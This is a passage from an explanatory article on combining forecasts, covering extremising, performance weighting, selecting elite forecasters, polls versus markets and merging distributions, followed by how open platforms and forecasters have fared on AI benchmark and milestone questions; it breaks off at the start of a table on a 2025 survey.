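Extremising the combined forecast of people who all know the same things makes it overconfident, and it also magnifies any bias they share. Suppose all five people in the example have overestimated how quickly companies will release new models, and the true chance is 60%. The expected Brier score would then be 0.025 higher (worse) for the unextremised forecast of 75.7% than for a forecast of 60%, and 0.061 higher for the extremised one.

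The formula also assumes that 50% is the natural starting point. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that when the average is on the wrong side of 50%, extremising can push it further from the truth. This can happen even if every forecaster reasons perfectly. Suppose benchmarks of a certain kind are beaten within a year 10% of the time, which means odds of 1/9. Two people each find separate evidence that multiplies the odds by four, so each says 31%. The two pieces of evidence together give odds of 16/9, or 64%. But extremising 31% with an exponent of 1.5 lowers it to 23%.

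The remedy is to extremise away from the base rate. If *B* is the odds of the event before anyone has specific evidence, the combined odds are

*B* × (*O*/*B*)ᵃ.

In the example, *a* = 2 gives the correct 16/9. For AI milestones, though, nobody knows the base rate well, because each new benchmark differs from the last and the pace of progress has changed. *Robust Recalibration* explores how to estimate the starting point from a single question.

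An operator with enough resolved questions can fit the correction to outcomes instead. The general formula is

new log odds = *γ* × old log odds + *τ*,

where *γ* makes forecasts more or less extreme and *τ* raises or lowers all of them. Developers of AI forecasting systems call this Platt scaling. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* notes that it improved Brier scores from 0.0999 to 0.0934 in work by Phan and others.

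A correction that would have worked on past questions may not work on future ones. Metaculus's crowd was clearly underconfident before 2020 but much less so afterward, so an exponent fitted to the early questions would have been too high for later ones. Forecasters on a public platform can also see the aggregate and may already have adjusted to it. For a new AI challenge with no resolved questions, an exponent close to 1 seems the safest choice.

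### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Giving more weight to the forecasters who seem better can make the combined forecast less accurate than weighting everyone equally. The operator has to estimate who the better forecasters are, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than correct weights would improve it.

If two people's errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1/*σ*², where *σ* is the typical size of a person's error. Suppose Gita typically misses by 15 points and Hugo by 20. The best weights are 64% for Gita and 36% for Hugo, which give an expected squared error of 0.0144. Equal weights give 0.0156, so knowing their skill exactly reduces the error by only 0.0012. If the operator mistakes Hugo for the better forecaster and swaps the weights, the error is 0.0193, which is 0.0037 more than with equal weights. The operator therefore has to rank the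 two correctly more than three times in four to do better on average than equal weights. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben, the more accurate forecaster led after ten questions only 68% of the time.

Correlated errors make weights even harder to estimate. If Gita's and Hugo's errors have a correlation of 0.5, Gita's best weight rises from 64% to 77%. At 0.8, it is 110% and Hugo's is −10%, which means the operator should subtract a tenth of his forecast. A few dozen questions can't establish a correlation precisely enough to justify a negative weight. High correlations are likely on AI questions because most people follow the same news.

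Performance weighting can still work if the operator estimates few parameters from a lot of data. The Good Judgment Project calculated everyone's weight with one formula instead of estimating each person's weight separately, and its fitting method kept weights modest unless the data clearly supported larger ones. According to Atanasov and colleagues, the most accurate forecaster still got about 16 times the weight of the median one in ordinary teams and 13 times in elite teams. The project had more than 300 resolved questions for fitting these weights, whereas an operator with ten AI outcomes has no basis for such a large ratio.

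Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tested many ways of weighting experts, including by the quality of their reasoning, their engagement and their willingness to change their minds. On three datasets, most of the methods beat the simple mean or median but differed little from one another in accuracy. So some weighting is probably better than none, but finding the ideal scheme is rarely worth much effort. While forecasters' track records are short, a sensible compromise is to calculate performance weights and then move them most of the way towards equal weights.

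### Less noise, less bias or more information

A combined forecast can be more accurate than the individual forecasts by cancelling their random errors, correcting errors they share, or pooling what different forecasters know. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) estimates how much each contributes.

Their model imagines that many signals determine an event, some pushing towards it and some against. The event happens if the sum of all relevant signals, *Z**, is above zero. Forecaster *k* sees only some of these signals, along with irrelevant ones, and their sum is *Z*ₖ. The model then defines

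- bias as the average of *Z*ₖ minus the average of *Z**,
- information as the covariance of *Z*ₖ and *Z**, which is how strongly they move together,
- noise as the variance of *Z*ₖ minus that covariance.

A forecaster with more information makes bolder forecasts that are still well calibrated, while one with more noise may be just as bold without justification. The researchers can't observe the signals, so they use many forecasts and outcomes to estimate the amounts of information and noise.

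They applied the model to Good Judgment Project questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. For untrained individuals forecasting 30 days before resolution, taking the mean improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by adding bias and losing information, for a net gain of about 0.05. Most of the added bias arose because the mean pulls forecasts towards 50%. Averaging probits, a transformation of probabilities much like log odds, avoided nearly all of it. The five example forecasts have a probit average of 75.3%, close to the 75.7% from the geometric mean of odds.

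More complex methods also reduced bias and combined information. The researchers' Bayesian aggregator estimates how much of the disagreement must be noise, then extremises to account for the rest. About half of its improvement came from noise reduction. The researchers also fitted a combination of recency weights, performance weights and a recalibration formula to past outcomes. Recalibration accounted for nearly all of that combination's reduction in bias and most of its gain in information, while the two kinds of weights reduced noise by similar amounts. Recalibration alone did about as well as the full combination, which suggests that an operator with enough past outcomes should fit it before adding elaborate weights.

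To test each fitted method on a question, the researchers trained it on all the others, including later ones that live operators would not have. Despite this advantage, recalibration sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before resolution, probably because it was fitted to irrelevant patterns.

For superforecasters, simple averages did about as well as the more complex methods, except shortly before resolution. The superforecasters had probably found most of the public information, so their forecasts differed mainly because of noise, which averaging removes. An operator who selects excellent forecasters and lets them share information may therefore gain little from a more complex method.

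For long-range questions, Satopää and colleagues suggest giving forecasters relevant base rates and then averaging their probits, because people are often about equally ignorant of the distant future. This is hard to do for AI milestones that lack good base rates. The Bayesian aggregator reduced the tendency of individual forecasts to be too close to 50%. But if a crowd greatly underestimates the pace of AI progress, moving its forecasts further from 50% will make many of them worse.

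### What the platforms compute

Metaculus's Community Prediction leaves out withdrawn forecasts. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update or reaffirmation, which is about five weeks on a one-year question. This removes stale forecasts that recency weighting would only discount, but it also removes forecasts from people who still hold the same view and didn't respond to the reminder. Metaculus leaves bots out of the aggregate unless someone chooses to include them.

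Metaculus used to calculate a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which it describes as weighting forecasts by past performance and extremising the result. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024, and users can now see it only in the Aggregation Explorer tool. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. The extra complexity barely improved accuracy overall, although the gap was much larger on a small set of AI questions.

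The Good Judgment Project's algorithm used only the most recent forecasts, weighted people mainly by accuracy but also by how often they updated, their time on the site and their test scores, and then extremised the weighted mean. For ordinary teams, the best results in earlier seasons came from using only the newest 20% of forecasts. For elite teams, the best share was 73%, perhaps because they kept their forecasts up to date and discarding them wasted good information.

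Good Judgment Open appears to use a simpler rule, the median of the most recent 40% of current forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's tournament results therefore don't directly show how accurate the site's crowd forecast is.

### Prediction polls and markets

A prediction poll asks people for probabilities and combines them statistically. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction polls or prediction markets. They forecast 261 events over two seasons of the ACE tournament. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters who had performed better, and recalibrated the result. The team polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. The analysis left out the superforecasters,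 according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so they can't account for the polls' success.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of polling, because people in the team polls could talk to one another while market traders worked alone. The market traders also traded only with each other, which works badly when few people take part.

Atanasov and colleagues later tested markets with an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade. If traders have bought *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, its price for Yes on a scale of 0 to 100 is

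100 × e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)),

where a larger *b* makes prices move less. The project used *b* = 250. In a new market, someone who buys 100 Yes shares moves the price from 50 to 59.87. In a randomised test with more than 1,300 traders and 147 questions, these markets were more accurate than the older kind, especially on questions with little activity. That should make them the better choice for technical AI questions, which often attract only a few dozen people.

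The polls, which again used teams and the full algorithm, had only a small lead over this stronger kind of market. Their Brier scores on 136 questions were 0.0075 better on the 0-to-1 scale, with a standard error of 0.005, so the difference could easily be chance. An operator can reasonably choose between the two systems on other grounds, such as whether it wants a record of each person's probabilities.

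A forecast can also combine market prices with traders' stated probabilities. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) studied a market whose traders had to state their own probability before each order. The combined stated probabilities were at least as accurate as the prices, and a mixture of the two was significantly more accurate than prices alone. So the traders' stated probabilities contained information that the prices did not reflect.

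### Merging whole distributions

The most common way to merge people's distributions on numeric and date questions is to average the probabilities at each possible value. If *F*ᵢ(*x*) is person *i*'s probability that the result will be at most *x*, the combined distribution is

*F*(*x*) = Σ*w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ(*x*).

Another method averages quantiles, the values below which each forecaster puts a given share of the probability. It averages everyone's 10% quantiles, then their 20% quantiles, and so on.

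Averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles can give very different results. Suppose Iris expects a benchmark score between 40% and 50%, Jonas expects one between 70% and 80%, and each spreads the probability evenly over that range. Averaging their probabilities puts half the probability in each range. Averaging their quantiles spreads all of it evenly between 55% and 65%, a range to which both Iris and Jonas gave zero probability.

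| Actual score | CRPS, averaging probabilities | CRPS, averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.079 | 0.133 |
| 60% | 0.067 | 0.008 |

When two forecasters disagree and one of them is right, for instance about whether a company will release its new model in time, it is better to average their probabilities. Averaging their quantiles is better if both have estimated the same true value with some error.

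Averaging probabilities also tends to produce distributions that are too wide. With equal weights, the variance of the combined distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Iris's and Jonas's distributions each have a standard deviation of about 3 points, but the combined distribution has a standard deviation of about 15. Some of this extra width is appropriate, because their disagreement shows that at least one of them was overconfident. But if every forecaster is well calibrated, the combined distribution will be underconfident, just as an average of probabilities is on a yes/no question.

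Date questions add the problem that an event may never happen. Suppose the scale ends at 2050, and a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of coming after that or never. That forecaster has no median date on the scale, so the operator can't average their median with other people's. Averaging probabilities still works, because everyone has given a probability for each date. If three people give the milestone chances of 10%, 25% and 40% by 2030, the combined chance by 2030 is 25%.

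Each date can be treated as a separate yes/no question, so the operator can also use the median or the geometric mean of odds at every date. Extremising is also possible, but it narrows the distribution. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 turns a 25% chance by 2030 into 16% and a 75% chance by 2040 into 84%, so the chance of the milestone arriving between those years rises from 50% to 68%. If the whole crowd's forecasts are a decade too late, extremising puts more probability on the wrong years.

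## Whether a selected group beats the whole crowd

An operator who keeps only the best forecasters gets forecasts with smaller errors but has fewer of them to average. The best forecasters may also think more alike than the crowd does, because they tend to read the same sources and use the same methods.

### Size, skill and similarity

The earlier formula for averaging assumed that people's individual errors are independent. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the expected squared error of the average is

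*b*² + *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*],

where *b* is the shared bias, *s* the typical individual error around it and *n* the number of forecasters. The correlation covers mistakes that people have in common on one question, such as believing the same false rumour about a release date. Such mistakes vary in direction from question to question, while the shared bias always points the same way.

Take a crowd of 100 people and two groups selected from it. The inputs in this table are illustrative.

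| Group | Typical error | Correlation | Squared error, no shared bias | Squared error, shared bias of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole crowd of 100 | 25 points | 0.3 | 0.0192 | 0.0592 |
| Best 5 | 20 points | 0.4 | 0.0208 | 0.0608 |
| Best 20 | 20 points | 0.4 | 0.0172 | 0.0572 |

The best five do worse than the whole crowd because five people are too few for their errors to cancel out much. The best 20 do better than the crowd, and with these inputs a selected group of eight would do slightly better too. A larger crowd would hardly help, since even an unlimited number of such people would have an error of about 0.019.

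However, small changes in these numbers would erase the advantage of the best 20. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the squared error of their combined forecast would be 0.0210, which is higher than the whole crowd's. The whole crowd would also be more accurate if the best 20 owed part of their records to luck and their typical error was really 22 points.

A shared bias of 20 points adds 0.04 to every group's error, so the choice of group changes the total error very little. Choosing the best 20 forecasters reduces the error by about 10% without the bias but by only 3% with it. If an operator could find people whose shared bias was 18 points instead of 20, the error would fall by 0.0076, nearly four times as much as it does from choosing the best 20 forecasters.

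### Fantasy soccer

The largest test of selection comes from fantasy soccer, a game in which people pick real players and score points when those players do well. Each week, participants name one player on their team as captain, and that player's points count double. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014) treated these choices as votes and calculated how many points a group's most popular captain would have earned over the 38 weeks of the 2012/13 season.

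They ranked 61,635 participants by predicted skill, using only the number of seasons each person had played and their average rank in those seasons. They had fitted the prediction formula to earlier seasons and to other people, so the ranking used no outcomes from the test.

Copying a random participant's choice of captain would have earned 212 points on average, and copying the whole crowd's choice would have earned about 280. Every group made up of the top 10,000 participants or fewer earned more than 300, although 93% of those 10,000 earned fewer than 300 on their own. Weighting the votes by predicted skill raised the groups' scores only slightly.

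Goldstein and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of a choice between two players. The *m*th best participant picks the better player with probability

1/2 + 0.3 × 0.98^(*m* − 1).

The best participant is therefore right 80% of the time and the 60th best 59% of the time. If everyone chooses independently, a majority vote is most reliable with the top 61 voters. Participants ranked below 61st still do better than a coin flip, but giving them equal votes dilutes the judgment of people who know more. An operator could use what they know by giving them small weights instead of dropping them.

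The top 10,000 were about a sixth of the crowd, which is a mild selection by the standards of a forecasting platform. On an AI question with 60 forecasters, the top sixth is ten people. The participants also had up to six seasons of results, a much longer record than most people have on AI questions. All the groups chose captains for the same 38 weeks, so a few lucky choices could have raised many groups' totals at once.

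### Small groups of judges

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, tested groups of two to ten people. They used 40 sets of laboratory estimates, in which nearly 1,400 participants guessed quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. In each round, they ranked people by accuracy in earlier rounds and averaged the estimates of the highest-ranked.

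The table gives each method's error as a percentage of the average person's error, so lower is better. The figures for small groups are averages over all group sizes from two to ten people.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 63% | 79% |
| Best person in the latest round | 88% | 85% |
| Best person over all earlier rounds | 75% | 90% |
| Small group, ranked on the latest round | 66% | 74% |
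| Small group, ranked on all earlier rounds | 58% | 76% |

Relying on the top forecaster alone was a mistake. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005, but ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation over the next six months.

The small groups did about as well as the whole crowd or slightly better. Only one of their four results in the table, the 74% on economic forecasts, differed from the crowd's by more than chance would easily explain. When people were ranked on their full records, a group needed seven members to beat the crowd clearly in the laboratory data and six among the economists. When the economists were ranked on only the latest round, three were enough.

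People who choose their own forecasters tend to pick too few. Mannes and colleagues paid 80 students to forecast interest rates over 24 periods by choosing among 11 economists. Only 16 did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time. Students who could pick any number of economists most often picked two. Always taking the top six from the previous period would have given the smallest error.

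Mannes, Soll and Larrick later extended the work to 90 data sets. They concluded that averaging the estimates of five knowledgeable judges is very accurate in a wide range of settings, though its advantage over the whole crowd was modest. In the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll says the method is meant for cases with "30, 40, maybe 100 people you could potentially ask". Many technical AI questions have about that many forecasters. But these studies measured errors in estimates of quantities, not probabilities, and in most of the laboratory tasks people could judge the answers at least roughly from experience.

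This method is attractive because the operator only has to rank people, not estimate exact weights for them. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman describe weighting the best-performing group equally as a way to balance the benefit of more information against the harm of less accurate judgments.

### Elite forecasters in polls and markets

The strongest evidence for selection comes from the last season of the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov and colleagues compared the project's elite "superforecasters" with crowds of ordinary forecasters about three times as large. One elite group of 139 forecast in a poll, and another of 122 traded in a prediction market. The ordinary crowds had 430 and 404 people. All four groups answered the same 136 questions.

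The table gives the Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The full algorithm is the project's combination of recent forecasts, performance weights and extremising.

| Method | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Poll, plain average | 0.114 | 0.083 |
| Poll, full algorithm | 0.102 | 0.078 |

The elite crowds' scores were about 21% better overall, and the difference was more than four times its standard error. The choice of people also mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing ordinary forecasters with elite ones improved the plain average's score by 0.031, while applying the full algorithm to the ordinary poll improved its score by 0.012.

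The elite crowds did better than the ordinary crowds because they were better at telling which events would happen and which would not. Extremising can't explain this advantage, since the full algorithm extremised both polls and a formula that only makes forecasts bolder can't add that ability. The elite and ordinary crowds were also similarly well calibrated.

A fairly small group of elite forecasters was enough to beat a much larger crowd. Atanasov and colleagues averaged the forecasts of two elite teams at a time, with 24 to 28 people per pair. The mean score was 0.088, and all ten pairs they tried beat the full algorithm's score with 430 ordinary forecasters.

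Forecasters who qualified through markets did as well as those who qualified through polls when both groups later forecast together in elite teams. Play-money profits are an unreliable measure of skill among ordinary traders, but finishing in the top 2% of a market still seems to indicate skill. However, the comparison included only 21 people who had newly qualified through markets.

Some of the elite advantage may come from the title, the workshops and, in the polls, having elite teammates. Better teammates don't fully explain it, because the elite traders worked alone and their market still scored 20% better than the ordinary one. The ordinary crowds were also at a disadvantage, because more than half of their members had joined that season and the project had removed their best forecasters. Since the study compared the elite with everyone else, we can't tell from it whether the elite would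 have beaten a crowd that included them.

### The best forecasters on Metaculus

A Metaculus employee made that comparison using the site's data on 1,033 yes/no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For every question, the analyst ranked the forecasters by their reputation before the question opened, then calculated what the Community Prediction would have been with only the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 of them.

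Metaculus used an internal reputation score to weight forecasters. New users started at −0.5. Each time a question resolved, Metaculus compared the points a user had earned on it with those of the other forecasters, rescaled the result to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and averaged it into the user's reputation.

The analyst compared several groups by Brier score, using the same recency-weighted median for each:

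| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Best 5 | Worse than the whole crowd, and worse than the remaining forecasters without them |
| Best 10 | Never clearly better than the whole crowd; better than the remaining forecasters only on questions with few participants |
| Best 30 | Never clearly better than the whole crowd; better than the remaining forecasters on questions with fewer than 200 participants |
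| Everyone except the best | Always worse than the whole crowd |
| Everyone except the worst 5 to 30 | Slightly worse than the whole crowd |
| Random groups | Much worse than the best forecasters |

On questions with at least 100 forecasters, groups of the best forecasters did worse on average than the whole crowd at every group size tested. Larger groups did better than smaller ones, as expected from the error formula.

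The Metaculus Prediction, the site's former performance-weighted aggregate, had the best score in most comparisons, though its advantage may have been smaller on questions with more forecasters. So the reputations were useful, but the site gained more by using them to weight forecasters than to exclude some. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights, because the Metaculus Prediction also extremised and didn't use a plain median.

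The smaller differences may be luck. By MacKay's rule, if two aggregates typically differ by 5 percentage points, confirming an advantage of 0.002 in Brier score could take up to 2,500 independent questions. The analysis had 507 questions with at least 100 forecasters, 175 with at least 200 and only 27 with at least 600.

All the groups' scores improved as the number of forecasters on a question rose. This is probably due more to the questions than to the crowds, since the curves for very different groups had nearly the same shape. Questions that attract many people may be easier.

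### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the studies made different comparisons. The Good Judgment Project compared its elite forecasters with a crowd that excluded them. In the equivalent comparison on Metaculus, the best 20 to 30 forecasters also beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, which include most technical AI questions. But an operator who has everyone's forecasts has no reason to leave out the best forecasters, so it is fairer to compare a selected group with the whole crowd.

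The selection was also much weaker on Metaculus. The Good Judgment Project took the top 2% of each group over three seasons with 85, 114 and 147 questions. The Metaculus analysis could choose only among people who had answered a given question. If 50 people answered, the best 30 are 60% of the crowd, so choosing them is barely selective.

Stale forecasts probably hurt the small groups on Metaculus most. Suppose each person returns to a question at random times, every 50 days on average. A week after a company releases a major new model, there is about a 50% chance that none of the best five forecasters has updated. In a crowd of 200, about 26 people will have updated, and it takes only about √200 ≈ 14 to move the Community Prediction substantially. The crowd's forecast then reflects the news even if its members are less skilled.

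The Metaculus analyst thought this explained a sizable part of the result. Ten excellent forecasters who spend one afternoon on a question might beat 200 others that day, yet lose to them over the next two years because the 200 keep updating their forecasts. The analysis scored forecasts over time, so it provides little evidence about one-off estimates of AI milestones.

The selection test by Karvetski and colleagues largely avoided this problem because it used only questions that received their first 30 forecasts within two weeks of opening. In this test, selecting people by their records did improve the aggregate, though less clearly when the aggregate was a median, which Metaculus uses.

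A similar test on Metaculus would compare forecasts only at times when both the best forecasters and the others had updated recently. It would also exclude questions that became nearly certain within a week, because scores on those questions mostly depend on who reacted first.

The reputation score may also have been a poor measure of skill. It depended on points, and people who started forecasting late on a question usually earned fewer of them. An accurate forecaster who joined many questions late could therefore have a worse reputation than a less accurate one who joined early. Ranking people by average Brier or log score at comparable times might have produced a better group.

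Dropping the worst forecasters did not help on Metaculus, although Budescu and Chen improved their aggregate by dropping people with negative contributions. New users on Metaculus started slightly below average, so a filter on low reputation may have removed mostly newcomers, some of whom were good. The results may also differ because Budescu and Chen used contribution scores, which are closer to what an operator needs to know, and a mean, which benefits more than a median from dropping bad forecasts.

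Finally, the Metaculus analysis tests only whether an operator should filter the forecasts it already has, not whether it should hire the best forecasters and give them time to work. The best forecasters on Metaculus were unpaid, did not know that anyone would treat them as a group, and may have spent five minutes on a question that interested them only slightly. An organisation that recruits the same people can pay them, ask them to update every week, let them discuss their reasons, and make sure that they answer obscure questions.

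Evidence from prediction markets also seems to support relying on a skilled minority. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram describes a study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion in trading from 2023 to 2025. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits, and their trades accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the outcome. The other traders produced most of the volume but did not make prices more accurate.

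The skilled 3% of Polymarket's 1.7 million accounts is about 51,000 accounts, far more than the number of people who forecast on most AI questions. Skilled traders need someone to trade against, and the majority's losses pay for their work, so removing the majority might drive them away too. A poll does not depend on its weaker forecasters in this way. The finding therefore supports giving skilled people more influence, but it is little help in deciding how small a polling crowd should be.

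### Crowd size against skill at a fixed budget

Excellent forecasters usually cost more per person than ordinary ones. They may charge $200 an hour, while many ordinary forecasters will take part for very little. None of these studies compares a small group of excellent forecasters with a large group of ordinary ones at equal total cost.

Suppose an organisation can spend $2,000 on forecasts for a question. It can pay five experienced forecasters for two hours each at $200 an hour, or pay 200 ordinary forecasters $10 each. If the forecasters have the typical errors and correlations from the first table and no shared bias, the expected squared error is 0.0208 for the five and 0.0190 for the 200, so the large crowd is slightly better.

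If two hours of research reduces the paid forecasters' typical error from 20 points to 18, the squared error of their combined forecast falls to 0.0168, which is low enough to beat the whole crowd. They need a typical error below about 19 points to justify their cost, and it is hard to know beforehand whether they will achieve that.

Extra money also reduces error more for the small group. With $4,000, the organisation could hire ten experienced forecasters, whose squared error would be 0.0184, or 400 ordinary ones, whose error would still be about 0.0189. It could also keep the same five people and pay them to work twice as long. The Metaculus data can't show whether adding people or hours would help more, because nobody recorded how much time each forecast took.

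A fair comparison also includes the cost of finding good forecasters. In the Good Judgment Project's last season, a returning participant who made at least 25 forecasts received $350 in gift certificates, and a new one received $250. If everyone qualified, the 139 elite forecasters in the poll cost about $49,000, plus their workshops, while the 430 ordinary ones cost at least $107,500. The elite crowd was cheaper and more accurate that year, but the project had first run three seasons with thousands of participants to find them. That expense makes sense for an organisation that will ask hundreds of questions over several years. For a single AI challenge with 20 questions, it would be far cheaper to recruit people who already have good records elsewhere, even though those records are mostly on other subjects.

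## How open platforms have done on AI questions

Most forecasters built their track records on questions about elections and economics, so resolved AI questions are the best place to check whether forecasters with good records also forecast AI well. Metaculus has the longest public history of such questions, but the most thorough analyses of it date from 2023.

### Metaculus's record up to 2023

In mid-2023, Metaculus analysed all its resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes/no and 88 numeric. The questions covered AI capabilities as well as funding, company strategy, laws and export bans. The analysis compared the Community Prediction with the Metaculus Prediction, the site's former performance-weighted and extremised aggregate. For both scores in the table, lower is better.

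| Forecast | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Numeric questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or an even spread over the range | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction and the Community Prediction both beat the uninformed baseline. The Metaculus Prediction was 12% better than the Community Prediction on yes/no questions and 7% worse on numeric ones.

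Even the larger of these differences could be luck. If the two aggregates typically differed by 10 percentage points, then by MacKay's rule the two-standard-deviation threshold for 64 independent questions is 0.025, the same as the gap Metaculus found. AI questions tend to be correlated, so the real threshold is probably higher.

### The "near chance" criticism

Metaculus published its analysis partly in reply to Grilo's (2023) *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, which reported that the Community Prediction scored 0.237 in the site's "Artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 for all questions. Since a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25, Grilo wrote that the crowd performed close to randomly on AI. Metaculus answered that this category contained only some of its AI questions, and that 0.207 on the full set was much better than chance. By then, Grilo had repeated the calculation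 on 64 questions in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023) and found almost the same score, 0.210.

You can't tell from a score of 0.210 alone whether the crowd forecast badly or the questions were hard. The score sounds poor, since Grilo points out that a forecaster would get it by giving 54% to every event that happens and 46% to every event that doesn't. But a perfect forecaster would also score 0.21 on events with a true chance of 70%.

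A more useful test is how often a crowd that knew nothing would do as well. Suppose a crowd answers either 30% or 70% at random on each question. Its expected Brier score is 0.29, and over 64 independent questions its average score has a standard deviation of about 0.025. A score of 0.207 would be more than three standard deviations better than expected. If the questions were so correlated that they contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the score would still be nearly two standard deviations better. Metaculus was therefore probably right that its crowd knew something about AI.

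The Community Prediction seems to have been much less accurate a year in advance. On the 13 AI questions that had a forecast one year before they resolved, it scored 0.254, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. On questions of all kinds, it scored 0.145 one year out. Thirteen questions is a very small sample, but people who use AI forecasts for planning usually need them at least a year ahead.

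### Why numeric questions went the other way

A Metaculus researcher looked at the worst numeric forecasts on AI and found that the Community Prediction had been overconfident. Extremising made this worse because it narrows the range of likely results on a numeric question, and the range was already too narrow.

Suppose the crowd spreads its probability evenly between benchmark scores of 40% and 60%, and an algorithm narrows this to between 45% and 55%. If the result is 50%, the CRPS improves from 0.017 to 0.008. If the result is 70%, it worsens from 0.167 to 0.183. The loss is about twice the gain, so narrowing the range improves the average CRPS only if such surprises are fairly rare.

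The choice of score also affects how good the record looks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined a prize contest commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The Metaculus Prediction had an average log score of 0.70 on these, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly scores zero. About 30% of the AI forecasts did no better than that, and Prieto concluded that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance.

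Many of the 88 numeric questions in Metaculus's own, more favourable analysis probably came from this contest. The two assessments differ at least partly because the CRPS limits the penalty for a confident but wrong forecast, while the log score does not.

Prieto also found that the crowd's errors depended on the subject. AI systems improved faster on benchmarks than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than it expected. When Prieto pooled all the questions, these errors cancelled and the crowd appeared unbiased. Forecasters who expected fast progress everywhere would have done well on the benchmarks and badly on the rest. An operator who selects people by their overall AI score could therefore miss those who are best on a particular subject.

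Each question in this contest had about 25 to 100 forecasters, and Prieto found no correlation between that number and accuracy. This is what one would expect if the crowd's main problem was shared bias.

### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

Benchmark progress surprised a different group of forecasters even more. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind on the best scores AI systems would reach by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The four benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The table shows the first year's results.

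| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, the forecasters had expected 52% in 2025, and AI almost reached that three years early. The whole jump came from one system, whose developers published the result on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% for the deadline would have looked slightly too optimistic.

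One explanation Steinhardt considered is that people may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question. Another is that Hypermind's interface limited how widely they could spread their probability. That limit does not explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, who forecast the same questions, had not reached the maximum spread there and thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. On MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his range.

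The forecasters may also have known too little about AI. To check, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group chosen for its good record and its interest in AI. Its members, with no limit on the spread of their forecasts, gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026. AI reached that score in 2022. So an operator who used these selected, better-paid forecasters instead of the Hypermind crowd would still have been badly surprised. Steinhardt, who knew the field well, had expected even slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind crowd did.

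He did much better the next year. In July 2022, he published his own forecasts for June 2023, and he later compared them with the others in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts on the same date but expected slightly more progress.

The Hypermind forecasters had another month to update their forecasts. Their range for MATH was narrower and contained the result, but the MMLU score was again far above their range. Steinhardt had already said publicly that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because he estimated that combining two existing methods would give about 74%. One participant thought that Hypermind's traders were less informed than other forecasters, and that a chart of current scores had lowered their forecasts.

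Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and then Hypermind. The ranking is fairly weak evidence for recruiting people who follow AI closely, because it relies mostly on two benchmarks in one year and Steinhardt was both a contestant and the judge.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey for 2025 provides a more recent test. The organisers took the median of everyone's central estimates, without weighting anyone by past performance. Epoch AI compared these medians with the results and reported how many of the participants' 80% ranges contained the result.

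| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing it |
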